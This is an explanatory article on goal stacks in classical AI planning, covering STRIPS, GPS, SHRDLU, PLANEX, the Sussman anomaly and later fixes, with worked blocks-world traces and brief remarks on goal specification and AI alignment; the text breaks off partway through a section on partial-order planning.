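# Goal stacks as the source of an AI system's motivation: how a written top-level goal drives behaviour

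## What is a goal stack, and what does it mean to write a goal down for a machine?

A goal stack is a data structure that some AI programs use to track the goals they have yet to achieve. It is a last-in, first-out list, and the program works only on the goal at the top. The designer or user supplies the goal at the bottom, and the program adds the others as it works out what has to happen first. The bottom goal is called the top-level goal because it ranks above the rest. Each goal is a sentence in a formal language, so the program can test whether it is true yet.

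The design grew out of programs from the 1960s and 1970s that planned actions for real or simulated robots. It matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because some accounts of advanced AI assume that a written goal of this kind would motivate the machine. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore disputes this assumption. If the assumption is correct, a machine's safety depends on how its goal is worded and how the machine interprets it.

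Loosemore gives "Put the red pyramid on top of the green block" as an example of a goal specific enough for the design to handle.

### The goal as a sentence

Suppose that a red pyramid and a green block stand side by side on a table, with nothing on top of either, and that a robot hand hangs empty above them. The program needs this scene in a knowledge representation language, the formal language in which it states facts about the world. The basic unit of such a language is usually a predicate, which names a property or a relation and is followed by the things it applies to. With R for the pyramid and G for the block, the scene becomes five facts:

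Ontable(R), Ontable(G), Clear(R), Clear(G), Handempty

Clear(R) means that nothing is on top of R. The notation is that of Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990), in *AI Planning*, a survey of the field's first thirty years. Loosemore's command then becomes one more sentence in the same notation:

On(R, G)

This sentence is a goal because the program keeps it on the stack and acts to make it true. If the same sentence were in the list of facts, it would only record where the pyramid is.

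In STRIPS, a planner designed for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, goals are literally written down. Facts, goals and subgoals are all formulas of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some" (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970, *STRIPS*). A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, tries to derive the goal from the facts. If it finds a proof, the goal counts as achieved. If it finds none within a set amount of effort, STRIPS looks for an action that would help.

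Their own example shows what happens to an English command on the way into logic. The task "push a box to place b" becomes

∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b))

or, in words, "there is some object u that is a box and is at b". The formula leaves open which box, as the English does. It has also lost the word "push". A box that the robot carried to b would satisfy it, and so would a box that had been there all along. On(R, G) has lost "put" in the same way, and it contains nothing about speed, care or the other objects on the table. With toy blocks the loss hardly matters, because the few actions available to the hand are harmless.

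The program can also count a goal as achieved when it is false in the world, because "achieved" means only that the theorem prover can prove the goal from the program's list of facts. If the pyramid slid off the block and no sensor registered it, On(R, G) would still pass the test.

In some programs, a written goal can be either a state of the world or an action. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes SHRDLU, a program that took typed English commands and moved toy blocks with a simulated arm. Its goals included states, such as a block having a clear top, and actions, such as grasping a block or putting it on another. Given the goal that a block have a clear top, SHRDLU first searches its database for a statement that the top is clear. If it finds one, the goal is satisfied and the arm stays still. If not, it runs a procedure that removes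 whatever is on the block.

### Operators

To change the facts, the program needs descriptions of what it can do. An operator describes an action by the conditions it needs and the facts it makes true or false. In the form that STRIPS made standard, it has preconditions, which must hold before the action; a delete list of facts that stop being true; and an add list of facts that become true. Two operators are enough for the pyramid:

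| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup(x) | Ontable(x), Handempty, Clear(x) | Ontable(x), Handempty, Clear(x) | Holding(x) |
| Stack(x, y) | Holding(x), Clear(y) | Holding(x), Clear(y) | On(x, y), Clear(x), Handempty |

Hendler and colleagues give Pickup in full. The entries for Stack follow from the scenes they draw before and after one block is put on another. x and y stand for any object, so Pickup(R) is the action of picking up the pyramid.

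The program works out the effect of an action by deleting the facts on the action's delete list and then adding those on its add list. Pickup(R) leaves Ontable(G), Clear(G) and Holding(R). Stack(R, G) turns these into Ontable(G), On(R, G), Clear(R) and Handempty. The goal is now among the facts, so the two operators in that order are a plan.

The fact Ontable(G) remained true through both steps although neither operator lists it. By convention, anything an operator does not list stays unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention because an earlier system, by Green, needed an extra axiom for everything an action left unchanged, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. The convention greatly reduces the work of finding proofs, but the planner cannot account for a side effect that nobody wrote into the operator.

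### Push and pop

Pushing an item puts it on top of the stack, and popping removes the top item. At the start, On(R, G) is the only item on the stack. The action Stack(R, G) would make it true, but that action requires Holding(R), and the hand is empty. So the program pushes Holding(R). This is a subgoal, a goal that the program adopts only because achieving it helps to achieve the goal beneath it. Work on On(R, G) waits until the hand has picked up the pyramid, which makes Holding(R) true. The program then pops Holding(R), and On(R, G) is on top again. The stack only keeps the goals in order, and the program finds the right action for each one by a separate search.

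The lecture notes *The Fox and the Crow*, which follow a textbook by the logician Robert Kowalski, express the same mechanism as condition-action rules for a fox whose goal is to have some cheese. If the top goal is to have an object and the fox is not near it, the fox pushes the goal of being near it. If the top goal is to be near an object and the fox is near it, the fox pops that goal. If the top goal is to have an object and the fox is near it, the fox picks the object up and pops the goal. Of the goals on the stack, each rule tests only the top one.

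Stacks get deep quickly, even on a table of toys. Winograd traces what happens when SHRDLU has to grasp one block, B1, while its hand still holds another, B2. The active goals, oldest first, are:

1. grasp B1
2. get rid of B2
3. put B2 on the table
4. put B2 at the coordinates (453, 201, 0)
5. move the hand to the matching point

Nobody asked for a hand at any particular point in space. That goal is there only because of the four before it.

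### Planning, control and motivation

People often confuse planning, control and motivation when they talk about a machine's "goals". Planning is choosing how to reach a goal, here by Pickup(R) and then Stack(R, G). Control is deciding which goal to work on now, here Holding(R) before On(R, G). Motivation is whatever explains why the program has this goal at all, with On(R, G) on the stack rather than On(G, R) or nothing.

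Most research has been about how to reach goals that somebody has already set. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) found far less work on how and why a machine should generate goals, and on how it should choose which ones to act on. Using a future household robot as its scenario, the survey divides this neglected area into three parts: encoding drives (how the machine represents its needs), generating particular goals from those drives, and selecting among those goals. Some researchers now study these abilities as "goal reasoning". *Toward Human-Level Goal Reasoning With A Natural Language of Thought* (Jackson, 2021) defines this as an agent's ability to "reason about, formulate, select, and manage" its goals.

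A stack is primarily a control device. It uses a fixed rule to select the next goal, and that rule doesn't specify where the bottom goal came from. The stack becomes a theory of motivation only if we also assume that nothing else in the system supplies goals. On that assumption, the sentence at the bottom is the only source of motivation, and the system pursues every other goal because of it. For example, without On(R, G), the system would have no reason to hold the pyramid.

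SHRDLU's goals can be traced back to the user's request. In Winograd's sample dialogue, the user asks for a stack made of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. The philosopher Jack Copeland notes in his commentary on the dialogue, reprinted in *SHRDLU the Robot*, that a green pyramid is standing on one of the red blocks, so the arm has to move it first. The user later asks why the program picked up the pyramid, and asks why again after each answer. The program replies that it did so to get rid of the pyramid, to clear the red cube, to put that cube on a green one, to build the stack, and finally "because you asked me to".

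Winograd comments that SHRDLU's record of subgoals gives the program "some understanding of its own motives". "Understanding" overstates what the program does, which is to look up its goals in a record. A stack alone could not provide that record, since popping a goal removes it, and SHRDLU keeps a separate list of past events that includes the larger goals but not the individual hand movements. Each answer in the chain cites another of the program's own goals, except the last, which cites a person because the top-level goal derives from no other goal.

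However, motivation need not start at the bottom of the stack. In a fuller version of the fox example, *The Fox and the Crow* gives the animal a standing rule, which it calls a maintenance goal: if I am hungry, I have food and eat it. When the fox registers hunger, the rule produces the goal of having and eating food, which starts the search for cheese. The stack can operate as before, but the motive now lies in the rule and the hunger that triggers it. The same notes describe a robot vacuum cleaner that works on two squares, repeatedly sucking if the floor is dirty and moving to the other square if it is not, and raise the question of whether it has a goal. An observer might well say its goal is a clean floor, but no such goal is written anywhere in the machine.

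In a goal stack, a subgoal cannot outlast its parent, because the program cannot pop On(R, G) while Holding(R) lies on top of it. *The self-organization of goals*, a chapter on a reasoning system called NARS, compares this to a subroutine in an ordinary program, which runs only as part of the routine that called it and ends no later. NARS instead processes a derived goal independently of its parent, so a goal adopted as a means can persist as an end in itself after the original purpose has gone, or even interfere with that purpose. The chapter calls this "goal alienation" and argues that it is unavoidable in any truly intelligent system, because no system has the resources to remember and recheck every derivation. If that is right, a strict stack keeps subgoals tied to their parents but makes the system less flexible.

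### Goals and utility functions

The goal On(R, G) is either true or false. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that outcomes can be ranked and traded off against one another. The two are easy to confuse because both can describe what the machine is trying to achieve, but they can lead to different actions in the same situation.

Suppose a tower of bricks stands near the green block. One plan is certain to get the pyramid into place but knocks the tower over. Another leaves the tower standing but drops the pyramid one time in ten. A program with the single goal On(R, G) has no reason to prefer the second plan, because the first is certain to make that sentence true and the tower does not appear in it. Now suppose a utility function awards 10 points for the pyramid in place and subtracts 4 for a fallen tower. The first plan is worth 10 − 4 = 6. The second has an expected utility,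 or average value, of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it scores higher, but only because someone included a penalty for the fallen tower in the function.

A goal can be rewritten as a very coarse utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome in which the goal sentence is true and 0 to every other. A goal stack adds a definite end. Once On(R, G) is true, the program pops it, the stack is empty, and there is nothing left to do. A utility function has no built-in end, since some other outcome may always have a higher number.

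Designs can also mix the two. NARS attaches a degree of desire to each statement and pursues only those whose degree is high enough. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) thinks many predictions about dangerous AI assume a hypothetical machine that has both parts. This machine stores goal statements in the same form as its facts and breaks them into subgoals, and it also has an expected utility function that scores states of the world.

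## How does a written goal become a sequence of actions?

The standard method goes back to the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed in 1957. STRIPS adapted it for a robot, and planning courses now teach a simplified version of STRIPS as the goal-stack algorithm. All three work backwards from the goal. Each finds something the goal requires and the present situation lacks, picks an action that would supply it, and treats whatever that action needs as the next goal.

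### The General Problem Solver

Means-ends analysis finds a difference between the present state and the goal, then chooses an action known to reduce it. Newell, Shaw and Simon's paper on GPS (Computers and Automation, 1959) illustrates this with a parent who has to take a son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent needs a telephone to tell the shop to bring one.

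GPS applies this to any problem that a user can describe in terms of objects and operators. In logic, for example, the objects are formulas and the operators are rules for rewriting them. The program has three types of goal, each with its own method:

- **Transform** object a into object b. GPS compares the two. If they differ, it sets up the goal of reducing the difference, and then the goal of transforming the result into b.
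- **Reduce** a difference between a and b. GPS looks for an operator that affects this kind of difference and sets up the goal of applying it.
- **Apply** an operator to a. GPS checks whether a has the form that the operator requires. If it doesn't, GPS sets up the goal of transforming a into that form.

To find a suitable operator, GPS uses a "table of connections" that shows which operators affect which differences. The table for logic covers twelve operators and six kinds of difference, such as a different connective or a different order of the parts. The designers supplied the table and ranked the differences so that GPS would deal with the hardest first.

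Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, uses a small logic problem to show the program at work. GPS has to transform R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R. In words, it starts with "R, and if not P then Q" and has to reach "Q or P, and R". With the 1959 rules, this takes three rewrites:

1. The two halves are in the wrong order. The table links this difference to a rule that swaps them, which gives (¬P → Q) ∧ R.
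2. The left half has "if-then" where the target has "or". Another rule rewrites A → B as ¬A ∨ B. Two negations cancel, so the result is (P ∨ Q) ∧ R.
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule gives (Q ∨ P) ∧ R.

GPS repeats the same cycle of transforming, reducing and applying for each rewrite. Newell notes that the program is always attempting "a single specific goal". When it finishes with that goal, it may return to the goal above or go down to a new subgoal. A goal stack works the same way, although GPS also keeps a record of the whole tree of goals.

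### STRIPS and Shakey

Shakey was a wheeled robot about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. It could roll from room to room and push large boxes. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) dates the project to 1966–1972.

STRIPS, Shakey's planner, keeps GPS's strategy but has no table of connections. When its theorem prover cannot derive a goal from the facts, STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the difference and searches the operators' add lists for a fact that would let the proof continue.

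Nilsson and Fikes give a simple example. The robot is at a, written ATR(a), and the goal is ATR(b). STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the known facts and fails, because no fact puts the robot at b. The operator goto(m, n), which moves the robot from m to n, has ATR(n) on its add list, so STRIPS sets n to b and takes the operator's precondition, ATR(m), as a subgoal. The facts satisfy this subgoal if m is a, so STRIPS applies goto(a, b) and can then prove the original goal.

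The add lists thus replace the table. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, count this among their key technical ideas, but they also point out that matching a goal to add lists ignores the delete lists. STRIPS may therefore select an operator that adds the missing fact but deletes another that the same proof needs.

*Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver* (Tate, 1975) explains why a robot can't plan by starting from the present situation and trying every possible action until the goal comes true. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, a robot that can go directly to any point has almost a million possible first moves. If the goal is to hold a ball that lies at A, means-ends analysis considers only the operators that lead to holding the ball. In Tate's example the only such operator is picking up the ball, which requires the robot to be at A, so A is the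 only destination it needs to consider.

The 1970 note on STRIPS described a program still under construction. A year later, Nilsson and Fikes reported its performance on three tasks set in a corridor with four rooms. The robot started in a room with three boxes and a light switch too high for it to reach.

| Task | Plan that STRIPS found | Total time | Time spent on proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light | Go to box 1, climb on it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb on it, turn on the switch | 113.1 s | 83.0 s |
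| Push three boxes together | Go to box 2, push it to box 1, go to box 3, push it to box 2 | 66.0 s | 49.6 s |
| Go to a place in another room | Go to door 1, go through it, go to door 4, go through it, go to the place | 123.0 s | 104.9 s |

Shakey could not climb boxes or work switches, so it could not carry out the first plan. In all three tasks, every operator that STRIPS applied during its search ended up in the plan. STRIPS was slow because its theorem prover used between 73% and 85% of the running time. Nilsson and Fikes attached little importance to the exact times because much of the program ran as uncompiled code. Tate described systems such as STRIPS as taking a long time to produce even short, straightforward plans.

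### The goal-stack algorithm

Spector's lecture slides, *Planning*, present the GPS and STRIPS method as a short loop. The version below adds a recheck of joint goals, which are sets of conditions that must all be true at once. STRIPS also makes this check, because it proves an operator's whole precondition as a single formula.

The program keeps a list of facts, a stack and a plan. At the start, the stack holds only the top-level goal and the plan is empty. The program then repeats these steps:

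1. If the stack is empty, stop. The plan is complete.
2. If the top item is a goal and the facts make it true, pop it.
3. If the top item is a single goal and it is false, choose an operator that has this goal on its add list. Push the operator, then push all of its preconditions as one joint goal.
4. If the top item is a joint goal and it is false, push each of its false parts as a separate goal. The joint goal stays underneath, so the program will check it again later.
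5. If the top item is an operator, apply it to the facts, write it at the end of the plan, and pop it.

An operator reaches the top of the stack only after the program has found its preconditions true and popped them, so the program never adds an operator to the plan before its preconditions hold.

The algorithm doesn't specify which operator to use in step 3 or in what order to push the false parts in step 4. If a choice doesn't lead to a solution, a full planner has to go back and try another. STRIPS does this with a search tree. Each point in the tree has its own version of the facts and its own list of goals, and new subgoals go at the front of the list. STRIPS therefore keeps many goal stacks, one for each line of search, and uses a scoring rule to decide which to extend next.

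### The red pyramid, step by step

The previous section put the red pyramid R on the green block G when nothing was in the way. Now suppose that a blue block, B, is standing on G. The pyramid is on the table and the hand is empty:

On(B, G), Ontable(G), Ontable(R), Clear(B), Clear(R), Handempty

The goal is still On(R, G). Besides Pickup and Stack, the program needs an operator for taking one object off another and an operator for putting an object on the table. UMBC's *Planning*, a set of university lecture slides, defines them as follows:

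| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack(x, y) | On(x, y), Clear(x), Handempty | On(x, y), Clear(x), Handempty | Holding(x), Clear(y) |
| Putdown(x) | Holding(x) | Holding(x) | Ontable(x), Clear(x), Handempty |

The next table shows the stack at each step, with the top item on the left and slashes between items. "Pre" stands for the combined preconditions of the operator immediately to its right. At step 2, the program has to choose between two goals that are not yet true, and here it works on Clear(G) first.

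| Step | Stack, top item first | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On(R, G) | False. Pushes Stack(R, G) and its preconditions. |
| 2 | Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | Holding(R) and Clear(G) are both false. Pushes both, with Clear(G) on top. |
| 3 | Clear(G) / Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | False, because B is on G. Pushes Unstack(B, G) and its preconditions. |
| 4 | Pre / Unstack(B, G) / Clear(G) / Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | True. Pops. |
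| 5 | Unstack(B, G) / Clear(G) / Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | **Applies Unstack(B, G).** The hand now holds B. |
| 6 | Clear(G) / Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | True. Pops. |
| 7 | Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | False. Pushes Pickup(R) and its preconditions. |
| 8 | Pre / Pickup(R) / Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | False, because the hand is full. Pushes Handempty. |
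| 9 | Handempty / Pre / Pickup(R) / Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | False. Pushes Putdown(B) and its precondition. |
| 10 | Pre / Putdown(B) / Handempty / Pre / Pickup(R) / Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | True, because the hand holds B. Pops. |
| 11 | Putdown(B) / Handempty / Pre / Pickup(R) / Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | **Applies Putdown(B).** B is on the table. |
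| 12 | Handempty / Pre / Pickup(R) / Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | True. Pops. |
| 13 | Pre / Pickup(R) / Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | Rechecks the preconditions of Pickup(R). All true. Pops. |
| 14 | Pickup(R) / Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | **Applies Pickup(R).** The hand holds R. |
| 15 | Holding(R) / Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | True. Pops. |
| 16 | Pre / Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | Rechecks Holding(R) and Clear(G). Both true. Pops. |
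| 17 | Stack(R, G) / On(R, G) | **Applies Stack(R, G).** R is on G. |
| 18 | On(R, G) | True. Pops. |
| 19 | Empty | Stops. |

The plan has four actions: Unstack(B, G), Putdown(B), Pickup(R), Stack(R, G). No shorter plan exists with these operators. The stack is deepest at step 10, when it holds nine items.

Now suppose that at step 2 the program puts Holding(R) on top instead. The same algorithm produces six actions:

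1. Pickup(R), which achieves Holding(R).
2. Putdown(R), because the hand must be empty before it can remove B.
3. Unstack(B, G), which achieves Clear(G).
4. Putdown(B), because the recheck has found that Holding(R) is false again, and the hand must be empty to pick up R.
5. Pickup(R), for the second time.
6. Stack(R, G).

The second action undoes the first. The program picked up the pyramid because Holding(R) was on top of the stack, and the algorithm didn't require it to check the goal below, which would need the hand.

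This ordering also shows why the recheck matters. Spector's shorter loop pushes each precondition separately and applies the operator once they are all off the stack. After the third action, it would apply Stack(R, G) while the hand was holding B. It would then add On(R, G) to the list of facts and report success, even though the plan could not be carried out.

STRIPS made a similar detour in its plan for the light switch, where the robot climbs onto the box, climbs off, pushes the box and climbs on again. Nilsson and Fikes attribute this to a search that tends to pursue one line as deeply as it can. In the operator descriptions, the robot must be on a box next to the switch to turn on the light, but it can push the box only from the floor. This suggests that the detour arose because STRIPS dealt with getting onto the box before moving it to the switch.

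In both examples the wrong order wastes two actions, and with other combinations of goals the result can be worse. A designer can reduce the problem by ranking goals, much as GPS ranks differences. If the program always dealt with Clear before Holding, it would find the four-action plan. But the designer would have to supply that ranking from knowledge of hands and blocks, since neither On(R, G) nor the algorithm contains it.

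### Carrying out the plan

So far the program has only edited its list of facts, and the robot has not moved. A real robot may bump into things, lose its grip or start with a wrong map, so Shakey had a second program, PLANEX, which ran the plan and checked it after each action. Making a new plan after every action would have been too slow.

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, starts from the observation that most facts don't matter to any particular plan. For each point in the plan, PLANEX works out the facts that must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed, a set that Fikes calls a kernel. It begins with the facts that make the goal true and moves backwards through the plan. At each action, it removes the facts that the action will add and includes the action's preconditions. For the four-action plan, the kernels are:

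| Next action | Facts that must be true |
|---|---|
| Unstack(B, G) | On(B, G), Clear(B), Handempty, Ontable(R), Clear(R) |
| Putdown(B) | Holding(B), Clear(G), Ontable(R), Clear(R) |
| Pickup(R) | Ontable(R), Clear(R), Handempty, Clear(G) |
| Stack(R, G) | Holding(R), Clear(G) |
| None, plan complete | On(R, G) |

Ontable(G) appears nowhere in the table, because no action in the plan depends on what G is standing on.

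Before each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the bottom row upwards and carries out the action beside the first true kernel. If somebody has already moved B to the table, the kernel for Pickup(R) is true at the start and PLANEX skips the first two actions. If the pyramid slips out of the hand and lands back on the table, the same kernel becomes true again and PLANEX repeats Pickup(R). If the pyramid lands on top of B instead, no kernel is true, and PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

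PLANEX would even repair the six-action plan. Before the robot moves, the facts already satisfy the kernel for the third action, Unstack(B, G), so PLANEX would start there and skip the first two actions, which pick up the pyramid and put it down again. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) noticed this effect in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* and described it as PLANEX remedying some of STRIPS's blunders.

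Fikes describes a longer example in which the robot has to push three boxes together using a map that shows box 1 in the wrong place, omits another box, and marks a closed door as open. On its way to box 1, the robot hits the unknown box, backs away, photographs it, and adds it to the map. PLANEX repeats the action, and this time the robot steers around the box. The robot finds nothing where box 1 should be, so it takes another picture and corrects the map. The map now shows that box 1 is already next to box 2, so PLANEX skips the push. At the closed door no kernel is true, so STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors, and the robot then returns to the last step of its original plan.

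To avoid checking the same fact more than once, PLANEX stores the kernels in a triangle table. Each action has a row and a column. For the pyramid, the cell in the column for Unstack(B, G) and the row for Stack(R, G) contains Clear(G), because Unstack(B, G) adds this fact and Stack(R, G) needs it. The table therefore also records why each action is in the plan. An extra column on the left holds the facts that must be true from the start.

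Fikes and colleagues used the same tables to let STRIPS learn from its solutions. They replaced the names of particular boxes, doors and rooms with variables, so that STRIPS could reuse all or part of an old plan as a single operator. They then ran STRIPS on five problems in a model of Shakey's seven rooms. One problem, which required the robot to enter a room and push three boxes together, took 14 minutes 9 seconds without stored plans and 4 minutes 37 seconds with them. STRIPS could solve the last problem only with stored plans, finding an eleven-action solution in just over nine minutes.

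Researchers still use these ideas. A blog post by dillonzchen, also titled *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes a 2026 paper that combines replacing names with variables and working backward to calculate what a plan needs. The resulting system beat the state of the art in learning policies for planning.

In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson note that PLANEX accepts whatever the sensors report, without considering that a sensor might be wrong. It also checks only the facts in the kernels, so it would continue the plan even if the robot broke something that the plan did not depend on.

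### What the choice of action depends on

In the pyramid example, only four things determine what the program does. The goal sentence and the operator descriptions determine which actions it considers, the list of facts determines which of those actions are needed, and the search rule determines the order in which it tries them.

Suppose the user asks for On(B, R), the blue block on top of the red pyramid. The program will return the plan Unstack(B, G), Stack(B, R). Stack requires only that the hand is holding B and that nothing is on top of R, and both are true after the first action. The program returns this plan even though a block cannot balance on the point of a pyramid, because the operators contain no information about shape. To prevent the mistake, a programmer would have to record which objects have flat tops and make a flat top a precondition of Stack.

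## Where does a goal stack go wrong on simple problems?

The red pyramid example had one top-level goal, but many tasks have two or more goals that must be true together. A goal stack handles them one at a time. A planner that finishes one goal before it starts the next is called a linear planner, and it works well if the goals are independent. If the steps for one goal disturb another, a linear planner can waste actions on a problem with three blocks and can fail completely on one with two computer registers.

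### The Sussman anomaly

Block C is on block A, blocks A and B are on the table, and the robot hand is empty. The user wants a tower with A on B and B on C, so the goals are On(A, B) and On(B, C).

The best plan has six actions: Unstack(C, A), Putdown(C), Pickup(B), Stack(B, C), Pickup(A), Stack(A, B). No plan can be shorter, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. The goal-stack algorithm doesn't find this plan, whichever goal it takes first:

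| Action | On(A, B) first | On(B, C) first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack(C, A) | Pickup(B) |
| 2 | Putdown(C) | Stack(B, C) |
| 3 | Pickup(A) | Unstack(B, C) |
| 4 | Stack(A, B) | Putdown(B) |
| 5 | Unstack(A, B) | Unstack(C, A) |
| 6 | Putdown(A) | Putdown(C) |
| 7 | Pickup(B) | Pickup(A) |
| 8 | Stack(B, C) | Stack(A, B) |
| 9 | Pickup(A) | Unstack(A, B) |
| 10 | Stack(A, B) | Putdown(A) |
| 11 | | Pickup(B) |
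| 12 | | Stack(B, C) |
| 13 | | Pickup(A) |
| 14 | | Stack(A, B) |

The ten-action plan appears in *Blocks World*, a set of university notes, and the fourteen-action plan follows from the same four operators. After eight actions, both runs have achieved each goal once, but achieving the second has undone the first. The program then rechecks the joint goal at the bottom of the stack, finds that the first goal no longer holds, and achieves it again. In the right-hand column, this undoes On(A, B), and restoring it takes two more actions.

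A planner without the recheck would stop after eight actions with half a tower. A textbook question, *Exercise 10.8*, calls a planner "noninterleaved" if it can only join a complete plan for one goal to a complete plan for the other. The noninterleaved planners of the early 1970s could not solve the problem, which is why people called it an anomaly. Its full name, the Sussman anomaly, comes from Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in his work on a program called HACKER.

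The best plan switches between the goals. Dyer, in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, points out that its beginning and end serve On(A, B), while the middle serves On(B, C). A stack can't make that switch. After the second action in the left-hand column, all three blocks are on the table and the hand is empty, so this is the ideal time to put B on C. But the stack, with the top item on the left, is:

Pre / Pickup(A) / Holding(A) / Pre / Stack(A, B) / On(A, B) / On(B, C) / On(A, B) ∧ On(B, C)

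Six items lie above On(B, C) on the stack, and the program has to clear them all before working on that goal. Its last action in clearing them puts A on B, which it needs to pick up next. Tate writes that a planner with this kind of list "becomes single-minded in its attempts to achieve that goal".

In this problem the wasted actions are easy to remove after planning. *Blocks World* deletes pairs of actions that cancel out, such as stacking A on B and then unstacking it, which reduces both the ten-action and fourteen-action plans to the best six-action plan. PLANEX, the program that monitored Shakey's plans, would skip the four wasted actions in the ten-action plan during execution, as it would the wasted steps in the pyramid plan.

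### Swapping two registers

Deleting wasted steps only helps if the planner reaches the goal in the end. Tate gives an example in which it never does. Register 1 of a computer holds the value c1 and register 2 holds c2, and the goal is to swap them:

Holds(1, c2), Holds(2, c1)

The only operator, Copy(x, y), copies the contents of register x into register y and erases what was in y. If a third register is free, three actions are enough to swap the contents of registers 1 and 2: Copy(1, 3), Copy(2, 1), Copy(3, 2).

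A linear planner that starts with Holds(1, c2) can achieve it at once with Copy(2, 1). Both registers now hold c2, and c1 is no longer stored anywhere, so nothing can make Holds(2, c1) true. If the planner starts with the other goal, it loses c2 in the same way. Backtracking doesn't help, because every subgoal the planner can derive from Holds(1, c2) is about where c2 is, and none of them leads it to save c1.

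The three blocks were a milder case because the robot could always take the tower apart and try again. A linear planner can recover from a bad order only if its actions are reversible.

Physical tasks can have the same problem. Tate's research began with a puzzle by Donald Michie in which a robot has to take a red object out of a room. It can leave only if there is a key at the door. All the objects already at the door are red, and one of two boxes contains only keys, but the robot doesn't know which. When it picks things up, it gets some of the objects at that place and can't choose which. If it brings keys to the door too early, they mix with the red objects and it can no longer be sure of picking up a red one. Tate's sixteen-action solution first moves some red objects to an empty table. He concludes that a planner like STRIPS could not find any solution.

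### Protecting and reordering goals

The first repair was to make the planner detect when it was about to undo its own work. Sussman's HACKER wrote small programs for moving blocks, corrected them when they failed, and protected each goal it had achieved. A top-level goal stayed protected until all the top-level goals were true, and a precondition stayed protected until the program carried out the action that needed it.

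Sussman (1973), in *Progress Report*, describes HACKER building a tower of A on B on C. It puts A on B first, then has to clear B to move it onto C. Taking A off would break a protected goal, so HACKER stops with the error "PROTECTION VIOLATION (ON A B)". It searches back through the goals that led there and finds that every way of getting B onto C requires moving A. It then rewrites the program to put B on C first.

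Sussman calls the new program correct, which is true if all three blocks start on the table. If C starts on A, the new order also fails, because the robot has to take B off C again to reach A. According to Tate, HACKER then allows the violation and ends up with the same plan as STRIPS. Protection catches the conflict as it happens, but HACKER responds by reordering whole goals, and neither order works here.

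Tate's own planner, INTERPLAN, can also move part of a goal. It keeps a table called a ticklist, with a column for each goal and a row for each situation, and uses ticks and crosses to mark which goals are true in each situation. If a later step would undo an earlier goal, the pattern of marks shows which two goals conflict. INTERPLAN can then reverse the order of the two main goals, or move the precondition that caused the conflict so that it is achieved just before the goal it would have undone. Tate calls the second option promotion.

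The three-block problem needs both reversal and promotion. Reversing the goals puts On(B, C) before On(A, B). Clearing A would then break On(B, C), so the planner promotes Clear(A) to the front. The order becomes Clear(A), On(B, C), On(A, B), which produces the six-action plan.

Tate shows that a linear planner leaves out possible orders even in a problem with just two goals, each with one precondition. Six orders of these four items keep each precondition ahead of its goal, but a linear planner considers only two of them. INTERPLAN begins with one linear order and tries others only when it finds a conflict that they might resolve. This keeps the search small when the goals turn out to be independent, as they often are.

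### Inserting steps earlier in the plan

HACKER and INTERPLAN both change the order in which the planner works on goals. According to Tate, two planners from the mid-1970s, Richard Waldinger's at SRI and David Warren's WARPLAN, still planned for each goal separately but could insert the actions for a new goal anywhere in the existing plan.

Waldinger's method is called goal regression. If the planner can't achieve a new goal at the end of the plan without undoing an earlier one, it moves back past the last action and works out what would have to be true before that action for the new goal to be true after it. It keeps moving back until it finds a place where the new steps don't undo an earlier goal.

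For the three blocks, suppose the planner already has the four actions that achieve On(A, B):

1. At the end of the plan, achieving On(B, C) would mean taking A off B.
2. Before Stack(A, B), the hand is holding A, so it can't pick up B.
3. Before Pickup(A), all the blocks are on the table and the hand is empty. The planner inserts Pickup(B) and Stack(B, C) here, which gives the best plan.

Goal regression can also solve the register problem. The plan currently contains Copy(2, 1), and the remaining goal is for register 2 to hold c1. The planner can add Copy(x, 2) at the end if some register x still holds c1 by then. Moving this condition back past Copy(2, 1), which overwrites register 1, shows that another register must already hold c1, so the planner inserts Copy(1, 3) at the start. The need to save c1 comes from the second goal, and regression lets the planner act on it before carrying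 out the first.

### Partial-order planning

Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH (1975) left actions unordered until a conflict forced one to come before another. Researchers call this partial-order planning. Instead of a stack, the planner keeps a set of open conditions, which no step yet supplies, and a set of ordering constraints, such as "this step before that one". It can work on any open condition at any time.

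Milos Hauskrecht's lecture slides for an introductory AI course show a later planner of this kind solving the Sussman anomaly. The slides treat picking up a block and putting it down as one move.

1. The plan begins with two dummy steps. Start supplies the initial facts, and Finish requires On(A, B) and On(B, C), which are the first open conditions.
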